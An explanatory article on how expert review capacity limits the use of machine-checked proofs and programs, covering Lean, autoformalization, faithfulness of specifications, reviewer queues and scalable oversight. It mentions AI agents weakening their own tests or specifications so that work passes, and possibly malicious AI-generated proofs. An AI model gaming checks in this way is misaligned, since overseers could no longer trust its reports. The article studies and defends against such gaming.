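# Expert review capacity as the limit once machine verification scales

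## What machine checking settles and what it leaves to people

Expert review capacity is the number of proofs, programs, research papers or other items that qualified people can judge with adequate care in a given time. For most of the history of mathematics and computing, those people did nearly all the checking themselves, but software now does a large share of it. Proof assistants check mathematical arguments step by step, test suites run programs and compare their output with what was expected, and AI reviewers read code and manuscripts for mistakes. AI has also multiplied the amount of work that needs checking. People still have to judge whether what passed the check is what somebody wanted, and few have the knowledge to do it. This division of labor is clearest in mathematics, where machines can do almost all the proof checking.

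### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Isabelle, Rocq and Lean are among the best known. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft, and it is now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

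Work in Lean starts from definitions, which explain terms such as "prime" using simpler notions. A statement uses those definitions to make a claim, and a proof justifies it. *The Math Is Haunted*, a beginner's tutorial, shows the layout using the theorem that 2 = 2. The theorem's name comes first, followed by a colon, the statement and then the proof. An author who has no proof yet can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean will process the file with a warning.

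People writing formal proofs use short commands, called tactics, to start a search for the logical steps, and hardly ever write out every step by hand. The search programs can be large and may contain errors, but correctness does not depend on them, because their output goes to the kernel, the small core of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects each proof. The kernel does no searching and only checks that each step of a fully explicit derivation follows by one of the fixed rules of the logic. The computer scientist Robert Pollack explained the reasoning behind this kind of design in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997). A formal proof may be far too long for a person to read with understanding, but a simple checking program is short enough to understand, and someone who trusts the program has reason to trust whatever it accepts.

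Most mathematics in Lean builds on Mathlib, a shared library whose definitions human experts have reviewed. Hales puts its size at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. New proofs can use the definitions and theorems without proving the theorems again.

Until recently, people had to translate mathematics into a formal language themselves. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI can now translate ordinary mathematical text or requirements into a formal language, which is called autoformalization. Hales reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced an autoformalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines of Lean and was produced in 11 days. No referee could read a proof that long, but a kernel can check it instead.

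### The statement proved and the statement meant

The kernel checks the proof of a formal statement, which is the theorem's claim written in the language of the proof assistant. It does not check whether that claim is the one people had in mind. Pollack separated these two questions in 1997. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether a file contains a valid derivation, which a machine can check. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the formula at the end of the derivation has the meaning its author claims for it. Pollack held that no machine can answer the second question, because one side of the comparison is informal and a person has to understand it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* likewise says that Lean can show that a statement has a proof but not that it is the intended statement. This second property is called faithfulness, which means that a specification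 or formal statement expresses what its authors and readers mean by it.

A very short example shows how faithfulness can fail. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published a two-line misstatement of it in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One line gives the statement a name and declares it a proposition. The other contains the claim:

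`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n+b^n ≠ c^n`

Suppose someone states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. This claim is false because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, and when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides equal 0. Lean still compiles the statement, because compiling only confirms that a statement is well formed, not that it is true. The version in Mathlib rules out only nontrivial solutions, those in which a, b and c are all non-zero.

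Someone would probably notice this slip, because a false statement has no proof, and anyone who tried to prove it would get stuck and recheck the wording. A careless author might instead prove its negation, which is easy, and announce a counterexample to Fermat. Mistakes that make a statement too easy are more dangerous, because then the proof succeeds. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, recall an early attempt to formalize quadratic reciprocity, a classical theorem about prime numbers, in Isabelle. The attempt defined "prime" in a way that no number satisfied, so the proof was valid but the theorem did not apply to any numbers.

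To catch such errors, according to Pollack, someone has to read the formal statement, any assumptions it rests on, and every definition it uses, directly or indirectly. They can skip material that appears only inside the proof, because it has been machine-checked. Mathematicians also test definitions on cases where they already know the answer. A test as simple as "is 7 prime?" would have exposed the Isabelle error. DeDeo and Duede point out that evidence of this sort accumulates and then levels off, and never reaches the deductive certainty that people associate with formal proof.

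Pollack hoped that the burden would shrink with time. Once mathematicians had agreed on formal definitions of the basic notions, new statements could use them without anyone needing to ask what they meant. Mathlib has achieved much of this. But Buzzard's example suggests a limit, because every notion in it is standard and the error lies in how the author combined them.

Autoformalization may also produce a formal proof that differs from the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) tests this with a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). A chatbot told to turn this argument into Lean returned a proof with the correct factorization, and Lean accepted it. This established the theorem,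 but a reader who took it as a check on the written argument would have believed a wrong proof. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. One is to find any formal proof of a theorem whose statement people have already translated correctly. The other is to translate a whole text, including its definitions and arguments, while preserving its meaning. Success at the first task, which is easier, is not evidence of success at the second.

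### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard was writing a month after OpenAI had released hundreds of mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code attached, and wanted to explain what the words "checked in Lean" are worth. The answer takes the form of four questions to put to any Lean repository (a stored collection of code), above all an AI-generated one:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
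2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

A machine can settle whether code compiles, but it may need to be a powerful one. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the computer soon ran out of memory. The proof compiled only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete a user's files.

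Code that compiles may still not prove the theorem it is supposed to prove. It might change a key definition so that the statement becomes trivially true, rely on an extra axiom, or leave a `sorry` where the hard part should be. A program named comparator guards against such substitutions. The user puts the intended statement in a separate file, and comparator guarantees that the submitted code proves that statement, provided that the sandbox and the kernel work correctly, according to its description on Reservoir, Lean's package index. The Lean manual recommends the tool for any proof that might be malicious, including all unreviewed AI-generated proofs. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Buzzard recommends it too. A machine can therefore check that the code proves the statement in the separate file, but a person must judge whether that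 statement is faithful to the theorem.

Kernel bugs are rare, but they do happen. In July 2026 a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of a well-known conjecture, which Lean's kernel accepted because of a flaw in the kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how the developers repaired the flaw within days. The standard defense is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different programmers, in the hope that a bug in one will be absent from the others (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Lean now comes with four additional kernels and a command that runs all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of the four has a machine-checked proof of its own consistency. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the compiler could still contain errors, so some trust is still needed, but mathematicians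 don't have to read anything to decide whether to trust the result.

The only remaining question is whether the formal statement matches the informal one, and Buzzard relies on people to answer it. A Lean expert can usually judge this quickly, but the work is slow when Mathlib lacks notions that the statement needs, because the reader may have to get through thousands of lines of new definitions to understand the claim. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addressed all four questions for that proof. Software answered three of them within a day, and the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory to vet the statement. Checking that still needs a qualified person after every available machine check has passed can be called "remaining judgment."

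### Programs and papers

In software, the counterpart of the formal statement is the specification, which is any precise statement of what a program must do, or what a theorem says, that a machine can check against. Tests try a program on particular inputs, while a proof covers every input that meets its assumptions. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes a compression library written in Lean with AI help. It was proved that compressing and then decompressing any input under one gibibyte gives back the original data, though later testing found bugs outside what the proof covered. The theorem also doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, which every user would expect, so two functions that merely copied their input would satisfy it.

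Unrealistic assumptions can do as much harm as omissions. John D. Cook's *Automation and Validation* describes formally verified collision-avoidance software that Cook encountered while working for Amazon's drone program. The guarantee held if two objects flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, but Cook remarks that nobody would need collision avoidance under those conditions. Cook thinks a person is far more likely to prove the wrong thing than a proof checker is to make a mistake. This is a practitioner's impression, not a measurement, but the examples from mathematics are consistent with it. *Defending the Loop* (Pesce, 2026) argues that proof can show that a program meets its specification, but nothing can guarantee that the specification captures what its author wants. Pesce sees a further weakness in tests, because an AI agent allowed to edit its own tests will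 weaken them.

Software teams have long relied on code review to catch what tests miss. A developer other than the author reads a proposed change, usually a pull request, before the team merges it. The reviewer looks for defects and considers whether the change does what the project needs and whether other people will be able to maintain it. A full set of passing tests helps the reviewer check for defects but is much less useful for deciding whether the project should include the change at all.

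Peer review is a similar institution in research. The editors of a journal or conference ask specialists whether a submitted paper deserves publication. These referees judge whether the paper is correct, new and important, and whether it properly credits earlier work. In mathematics, a Lean proof could spare them much of the work of checking correctness. It doesn't help with the other judgments, because Lean's kernel accepts any valid proof, whether the statement is as trivial as 2 = 2 or as important as Fermat's Last Theorem. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on AI and mathematics, makes the stronger claim that the certificate settles whether a statement is true, while acceptance by mathematicians decides "whether it is yet mathematics." The mathematician Terence Tao, in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), likewise holds that authors and their tools cannot produce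 this acceptance by themselves. It comes from editors and referees, who work as volunteers and get little credit for it.

The same division matters for people who supervise AI. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI whose work is too large or too difficult for people to check directly. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes formal verification as one such method, in which a verifier checks the answer and a human checks the question.

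Judging whether a specification is faithful, a code change is worth having or a paper is important requires experts, who take years to train. Their review capacity may become the limit on how much machine-checked work everyone else can safely use. Tao expects AI-generated proofs to pile up faster than people can referee and absorb them unless mathematicians change their policies and culture. Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, sees a more manageable task, because people need to judge only the statement, definitions and assumptions, which are a short part of the argument, and machines can handle everything that follows from a faithful specification. A more radical proposal is to give the remaining judgment to AI reviewers, but Tao would use such tools only as filters to save experts' time. Authors could also be asked to do more of the checking, so that experts see their work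 only after they have done everything possible to make it easy to judge.

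## The case that expert judgment becomes the limit

Some mathematicians, computer scientists and economists doubt that machine checking will free up experts for long, because AI adds to the work that needs judging even as it makes each judgment faster.

### Tao's pipeline from proof to textbook

Tao's essay grew out of a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. Tao assumes, without arguing for it, that AI tools will soon do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics at a reasonable cost, and asks what mathematicians would want from such tools. He starts with the obvious answer, to solve as many open problems as possible, and revises it four times.

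Rewarding solutions alone would bring in many wrong ones, so someone or something has to verify them. A proof may be verified without anyone understanding it, so it also needs a clear explanation. Even a clear proof adds little to its field until other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work. Finally, the most important results should go into textbooks and reference works, with the right proof in place of the first one, a step Tao calls canonicalization. The single goal of solving problems thus becomes a five-stage pipeline of generation, verification, exposition, acceptance and canonicalization.

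Mathematicians rarely had to spell out the later stages, because progress on one goal usually brought progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem often had to invent a technique, which attracted other researchers, who taught it to students and wrote books about it. So the number of solved problems was a fair measure of the health of the subject. Tao expects AI to break this link, since it can produce a solution without the technique, the researchers or the books. He cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

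Tao predicts that if mathematicians carry on as before, backlogs will form at four stages. AI-generated proofs will pile up faster than anyone can verify them, and verified proofs will pile up faster than anyone can write them up readably. Correct, readable papers will overwhelm the volunteers who referee them, and the papers that get through will be too numerous for the community to work into definitive form. Autoformalization can shorten the first backlog, and AI that writes better can shorten the second, but this sends more papers to the referees and makes the later backlogs worse.

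Some of this had already begun when Tao wrote. In August 2026, the Erdős problems database, a website of open problems, held dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many were probably correct, but in a substantial number of cases no expert had volunteered to vouch for them, and several submitters said they weren't qualified to do so. A few dozen proofs on one website are weak evidence of a general backlog, and Tao notes that refereeing was under strain before modern AI. By October, Tao no longer treated the scenario as hypothetical. He wrote in *Math 2.0*, his slides for a lecture at Caltech, that mathematics was entering an era of "proof abundance" (Tao, 2026).

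Better tools can speed up the first three stages, but authors cannot use them to bring about acceptance, which depends on what other people come to know and do. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) explains why acceptance takes so much work. People gain a deep understanding of an idea only by questioning it and reconstructing it for themselves, and each new reader has to do this again. Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Even if the proof is valid, other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully, so it has had much less influence than a proof of that conjecture should.

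AI-generated proofs can make this work harder. A human author can describe the false starts and insights that led to a result, but current AI tools reveal little about how they found it. Their writing also tends to over-explain trivial steps and under-explain new ones. Tao adds that a proof can be too polished. When human authors struggle with a step, they often leave signs, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that help readers see where to slow down. A proof without these signs is pleasant to read but hard to learn from, because every step looks equally easy.

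Canonicalization takes even longer, because it needs broad agreement about how a subject should look. It matters most to people outside mathematics. Tao said at the July lecture that engineers and physicists won't dig through the latest journal papers for results they can use, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

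### The social process behind belief in a proof

The idea that people, and not logic alone, establish a theorem long predates AI-generated proofs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, used it to attack program verification, the attempt to prove that software meets its specification. They described a proof as a message that a mathematician explains to colleagues, then writes up if they find it interesting and believable. Referees read it, followed by a wider audience. Readers who believe it put it in their own terms, generalize it and use it elsewhere, and confidence in the theorem grows each time.

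Expert attention was already scarce. De Millo and colleagues cited an estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, most of which everyone ignored. Errors could survive for years even in prominent work. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color conjecture, which says that four colors are enough for any map, stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw.

De Millo and colleagues thought that program verification could never have a social process of this kind, because formal verifications were too long and dull for anyone to read. They also thought the problem of faithfulness was especially hard for software, because real specifications were long and changed constantly. The payroll of the French national railroad alone involved more than 3,000 pay rates. A programmer whose verifier printed "VERIFIED" would know that the program matched its specification,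 but not the limits within which it would work or what would happen beyond them.

Part of this argument now looks wrong. De Millo and colleagues held that a verification was worthless unless people could read it, but people can have good reason to trust Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without reading it. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to them in 1979 in *Letter to the Editor*, and later wrote in a note on that letter that they had made excellent observations but drawn some wrong conclusions about verification. Their points about meaning and use are harder to dismiss.

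Two of the three returned to the subject after OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 manuscripts claiming full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Lean had verified 162 of the manuscripts. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that the cost of producing a proof has fallen to almost nothing while human attention remains finite. They report that mathematicians had to spend days examining the definitions before they could audit the proofs.

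They use Euler's formula for solids with flat faces to show how hard definitions can be. Under the formula, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. This is true of a cube, but the total is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame. Mathematicians needed about a century of debate and counterexamples to define the solids for which the formula holds.

DeMillo and Lipton go further than Tao and say that an unreadable machine proof does not function as a proof at all. This seems too strong, because people can stop looking for counterexamples to a verified theorem and rely on it in their own work. DeMillo and Lipton grant that machine verification gives some grounds for belief. The case that expert judgment is scarce needs only their weaker claim, that people have limited time to find out what a result means and whether it matters.

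### What AI output is worth if nobody can check it

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument to the whole economy. In their model, every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. More computing power and knowledge drive down the cost of automation. The cost of verification depends on people:

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the expert's wage, t is the time it takes to find out whether an output is good, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. Finding out takes milliseconds for a compiler error but can take years for a venture capital investment. More experienced experts can anticipate the outcome sooner, but they also cost more. If wages rise faster than experience, using a more experienced expert makes verification more expensive.

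In Catalini and colleagues' model, AI work adds value only when the AI is cheaper than a human worker and checking its output costs less than somebody is willing to pay. They call the proportion of tasks that meet both conditions the verifiable share, and multiply it by the total amount of AI labor to get the useful part. If AI systems did 1,000 units of work and the verifiable share were one-fifth, only 200 units would be useful. Firms would have reasons to deploy much of the other 800 unchecked, because they would keep the gains while other people bore most of the harm.

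The argument is theoretical, and its conclusion depends on the assumption that human time and experience limit verification much more tightly than anything limits automation. Catalini and colleagues also treat mathematics as an easy case, writing that people can safely use AI to discover proofs because they can check an answer without understanding how the AI found it. Their claim is true of verification, the second of Tao's stages, but it leaves out acceptance and canonicalization.

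Mathematics can also become a hard case when people act on a theorem. Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, imagines an AI system that designs a fusion power plant based on principles nobody had thought of and provides mathematical guarantees of its safety. The guarantees would hold only within a model of the plant. Before building the plant, people would have to understand the model, the experimental evidence for it and how far it might be wrong.

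### The capacity arithmetic

The economic model sets a price above which checking is not worthwhile, but a simpler calculation, with illustrative numbers, shows how quickly a group of reviewers could reach capacity. Suppose a full review takes c hours, a review after machine checking takes s hours, and a fixed pool of reviewers has H hours a year. The pool can handle H/c items a year without machine checking and H/s with it, so machine checking raises capacity by a factor of c/s.

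If machine checking cuts a full review from 40 hours to one, reviewers with 4,000 hours a year between them can review 4,000 papers instead of 100. But if the number of papers also rises from 100 to 4,000 a year, the reviewers are as busy as before. If it rises to 8,000, the backlog grows by 4,000 papers every year.

Steady growth uses up even a large gain fairly soon. A 40-fold gain lasts about 5.3 years if output doubles every year and 1.6 years if it grows tenfold every year. Hiring enough reviewers to expand the pool by 5 percent a year would extend the 5.3 years by only about five months. Reviews may also get longer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the supervision of AI output, defines reviewers' load as the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one takes to review, so the two growth rates compound. If the number of outputs grows by 50 percent a year and the time per output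 by 20 percent, the load grows by 80 percent.

Delays become serious before the pool is full. Papers arrive irregularly, and a busy reviewer has little spare time to catch up after a rush. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, one reviewer takes papers in order, and both the gaps between arrivals and the lengths of reviews vary randomly. If ρ is the fraction of the reviewer's time that is in use, the average wait before a review starts is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average length of a review. For reviews that average one hour, this gives:

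| Reviewer's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 9 hours |
| 95% | 19 hours |
| 99% | 99 hours |

If a reviewer working at 90 percent of capacity receives a tenth more papers, the load rises to 99 percent and the average wait becomes eleven times as long. At 100 percent, the average wait grows without limit. Papers would wait less if several reviewers shared a queue, but the wait would climb in the same way as the group approached full capacity.

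The figures get worse if some of the remaining work is unusually hard, such as judging statements that need concepts missing from Mathlib. Suppose nine papers in ten still take one hour but the tenth takes 20 hours. The average rises to 2.9 hours, and the gain in capacity falls from 40-fold to about 14-fold. Long reviews also delay the papers queued behind them. With this mix, papers would wait an average of about 63 hours for a reviewer who was busy 90 percent of the time, compared with 9 hours in the table.

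A tool that saves time on the average task can still slow a team down. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow in which people do some tasks by hand and review AI drafts of others. In this model, AI can reduce the average human time per task and still increase the average wait across the whole workflow, for example because review times are uneven.

### Assumptions that could fail

Mathematicians have always left most theorems unread, whereas the arithmetic is based on the assumption that every item needs review. DeMillo and Lipton say that mathematicians owe no attention to a repository of proofs, and that whoever produces a result must show why it matters. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to check samples and to pay for experts where failure would be costly. An unread theorem does little harm if nobody relies on it, so a large backlog in mathematics could be tolerable. Unreviewed software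 is more dangerous, because a company may run it anyway.

Skipping the easy items also saves less time than it seems to. Suppose 80 of 100 papers take 20 hours each to review and the other 20 take 120. A filter that removed all the easy papers would cut the number of reviews by 80 percent but the hours by only 40 percent.

Another assumption is that the supply of reviewers grows slowly. Sahai wants society to train many more mathematicians as a reserve it could call on to understand important AI discoveries. Catalini and colleagues fear that the supply will shrink, because people become experts by doing routine work that AI is taking over. They cite a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The figure covers young workers in general, so it is only indirect evidence about future reviewers.

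Existing experts could also spend more of their time on review. Tao wants mathematicians to give more weight to refereeing and exposition, and less to being first to solve a problem. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026), who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, doubts that this will attract many people, because checking large numbers of AI-generated papers sounds boring. Weinreich also says that journal editors often struggle to find even one referee for excellent work. Even if experts doubled their reviewing hours, a doubling of output would cancel the gain.

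AI reviewers could make a much bigger difference if they could supply the judgment that experts now provide. Weinreich expects companies to offer this service. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks, so that the amount of verified work appears to hold steady while undetected errors increase. How serious this is depends on how often the two systems make the same mistakes, which their theory cannot determine. Sahai objects instead that people would be accepting enormously consequential decisions for reasons that no human community understood. More reliable AI reviewers would not resolve that objection, but if they existed, people could choose whether to keep humans as the limit.

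Finally, the argument holds only if s, the time a person must spend after machine checking, stays well above zero. For some work, s is close to zero. Once experts have vetted a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, software can check any number of proofs against it without anyone rereading the statement. New theorems need new statements, but judging one that uses familiar definitions may take only an hour.

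An hour is not enough to understand a difficult proof and build on it. Cohn describes AI-generated solutions as often cryptic and needlessly complicated, and can only hope that going through one is easier than solving the problem from scratch. If going through a solution takes 40 hours, s is as large as c and machine checking gives no relief. The size of the bottleneck therefore depends heavily on whether people need to understand the proof or only the statement.

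## The case that short specifications keep human review manageable

Some people who expect AI to write most proofs and programs are less worried about a shortage of reviewers because they think a qualified person needs to read only the statement or specification, which is short, and can leave the rest to a proof checker. In the capacity arithmetic, they expect s, the time a person spends on each item after machine checking, to stay small however long the proofs and programs become.

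### Checking the question instead of the answer

Miranda argued in April 2026 that when a machine checks a theorem's proof, a person needs to check only the theorem's statement, which can be far shorter. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes up hundreds of pages, but the theorem can be stated in one line. Miranda was responding to a discussion among lab colleagues about AI coding assistants. One colleague worried that AI produces text faster than anyone can read it, so researchers skim it, trust it and move on. Another had met students who were sure they had found something but couldn't explain why. Miranda also felt tempted to skim and trust AI output, but thought the worry treated all checking as a single task.

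Miranda admits that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, and claims only that checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof. Skimming the statement gains nothing, so reviewers must concentrate as hard as before, but on a much shorter text. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in geometry, and Miranda added that informal expert review would not keep up as AI arguments moved further beyond human ability. Miranda and Tao agree that expert attention is scarce but disagree about how much of it each new result needs.

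Miranda also suggests that most of what people care about, even love, could in principle be put into mathematical form. This is the least convincing part of the argument. A formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem can be checked against a meaning that mathematicians agreed on centuries before Lean existed, but people have no comparable agreement about love.

### Programs that nobody reads

Programmers rarely prove their code correct because a proof usually costs more than the bugs it would prevent, as the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann explained in *Prediction* (2025). In 2009, the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of code. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for every line of code.

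Kleppmann expects AI to remove most of this cost. Language models make things up, but this does little harm in a proof, because the checker rejects an invalid one and the AI has to try again. An engineer could write a specification, have AI produce both the program and the proof, and never look at the code, just as programmers today ignore the machine code a compiler produces. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler starts from a complete program, which largely settles what the machine code must do, whereas a specification can leave a lot open. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty would move to the specification and that reading one takes expertise. AI could help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and Kleppmann considers the risk of losing some meaning manageable.

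De Moura, the creator of Lean, compares proof with current software review. Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed through two years of code review and exposed the private communications of millions of people. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), he predicts that writing specifications will become the core of engineering, but he does not say that nobody will need to read code.

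He also offers a way to make specifications easier to write. A slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. For example, a program that finds the shortest route between two cities by trying every route would take far too long in practice, but almost any programmer could see that it was right. AI could then write a fast program and prove that it always gives the same answer.

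Another of de Moura's examples shows what experts would still have to contribute. An AI system rewrites an encryption library, and the new code passes every test. But its running time varies slightly with the secret key, so an attacker who measures it could learn something about the key. Trying to prove that the running time does not depend on the key would expose the flaw immediately. Someone first has to know that timing matters and put that requirement in the specification.

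*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for doing without code review. An engineer would read a 25-line specification instead of 5,000 lines of AI-written code, which is 200 times less text. Even if a line of specification took 20 times as long to judge as a line of code, the engineer could review ten times as much software.

Hickey worries that an AI system might weaken a specification to make it easier to satisfy, so software would screen each change before a person saw it. It would reject any proof with unproved assumptions and require an example that meets the specification's conditions, because a guarantee is empty if nothing can meet them. It would also plant bugs in the program and check that each one made the proof fail. If a proof still holds after a bug is added, the specification is probably missing something. Replacing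 both halves of the compression library described earlier with plain copying, for instance, would have exposed the gap in its theorem. Finally, a second AI system would work out sample inputs and outputs from the original plain-language request and prove that the specification implied them.

Most of this is still a proposal. Hickey estimates that it would cut the attention spent on review by more than 90 percent, but nobody has measured the saving. Nobody knows how easily ordinary engineers could read the specifications either. Hickey has designed an experiment to test this but has not yet run it. On each of five software components, an AI system cost more when it had to specify and verify its own code, by a factor of up to 2.9. That test used one model and three runs per condition, so it is weak evidence about larger programs.

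### The Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians have a longer record of using computers to finish checking proofs that human reviewers could not. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres can fill more than about 74 percent of space, the density of oranges stacked in a pyramid. The proof combined hundreds of pages of text with computer calculations too large for anyone to check by hand.

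The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, the head of the panel reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but could not certify all of the calculations. An editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would never be able to certify it. The journal published the proof in 2005 anyway.

Hales had already decided to settle the matter with a formal proof, in a project called Flyspeck. He and his collaborators finished it in 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. Their theorem takes only a few lines to state. It limits how many sphere centers can lie within a given distance of a point, and a mathematician can compare it with Kepler's claim without following the calculations.

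Flyspeck showed that a formal proof could provide certainty that a dozen expert referees could not, but it did not show that formal proof saved labor, since the project took far longer than the refereeing had. AI has since made formal proof a way to save labor, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much it can save.

### The Riemann hypothesis, certified in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It is the conjecture that every point where the function equals 0 has real part 1/2, apart from a well-understood family called the trivial zeros. If true, it gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

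On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude, without a readable paper. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the release consisted of 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines of code, some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no explanatory comments. Alpöge acknowledged not yet having mastered large parts of the argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct.

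**The statement.** Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge's final theorem used it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the project behind it sixteen months earlier. In words, the definition says that a complex number s has real part 1/2 whenever it meets three conditions:

- The zeta function equals 0 at s.
- s is not −2, −4, −6 or any other negative even number.
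- s is not 1.

Negative even numbers are the trivial zeros. The last condition is needed because the zeta function has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires every function to return a value for every input. If Lean's value at 1 were 0, a definition without this condition would be false. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the definition, and Loeffler and Stoll's project had used the surrounding theory to prove a classical theorem about primes. That proof would probably have failed if the basic definitions were wrong.

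Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all the files without errors on the day of the release. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also records that more than 8,000 Mathlib files used in the build matched the official copies byte for byte. This mattered because someone could have altered a definition inside Mathlib. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, a file that contains the complete derivation but no executable code. Checking this file instead of the original code protected the results from any malicious code in the release.

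The community wrote a separate file that imported only Mathlib and stated the Riemann hypothesis without proving it. Two independently written tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to the statement in this file. Sutherland also listed every axiom the theorem depended on and found only Lean's three standard ones. A `sorry` anywhere in the argument would have appeared as an extra axiom.

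Lean's kernel rechecked all 175,187 files and accepted each one. The volunteers also ran independently written checkers in case the kernel had another bug. Nanoda, which is written in Rust, checked the exported proof in 28 minutes. Con-leche, which comes with a machine-checked proof of its own reliability, took just over three minutes. No checker found an error, though older versions of two checkers could not process the file and another ran out of time on five files until Sutherland raised its limit.

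Some of the slowest runs, including comparator's full set of kernel checks, were unfinished on November 22, according to Maier, so the communities issued their certificate without waiting for them. This was a small risk because the proof had already passed many independent checks.

Almost none of this work required anyone to understand the proof. Number theorists had to judge one short definition, which they had done before the proof existed. The volunteers needed technical skill and large computers, but they did not need to know why the Riemann hypothesis was true.

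Vetting the statements in advance helped again five days after the release, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The statements were identical to those in the first release, so nobody had to review them again. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that by November 26 the new version had passed every check, including all six kernels in comparator's strictest mode.

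Alpöge's proof contrasts with one made public the same day, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI and Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months studying the draft. Within about eight hours of the posting, according to Torres, readers were reporting problems that AI models had helped them find.

### What the certificate covered

Alpöge announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but the communities certified only the ordinary one. The generalized version is a similar claim about a larger family of functions. Alpöge's release covers only part of that family, the Dirichlet L-functions, which determine how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. Mathematicians often use the name for broader families as well.

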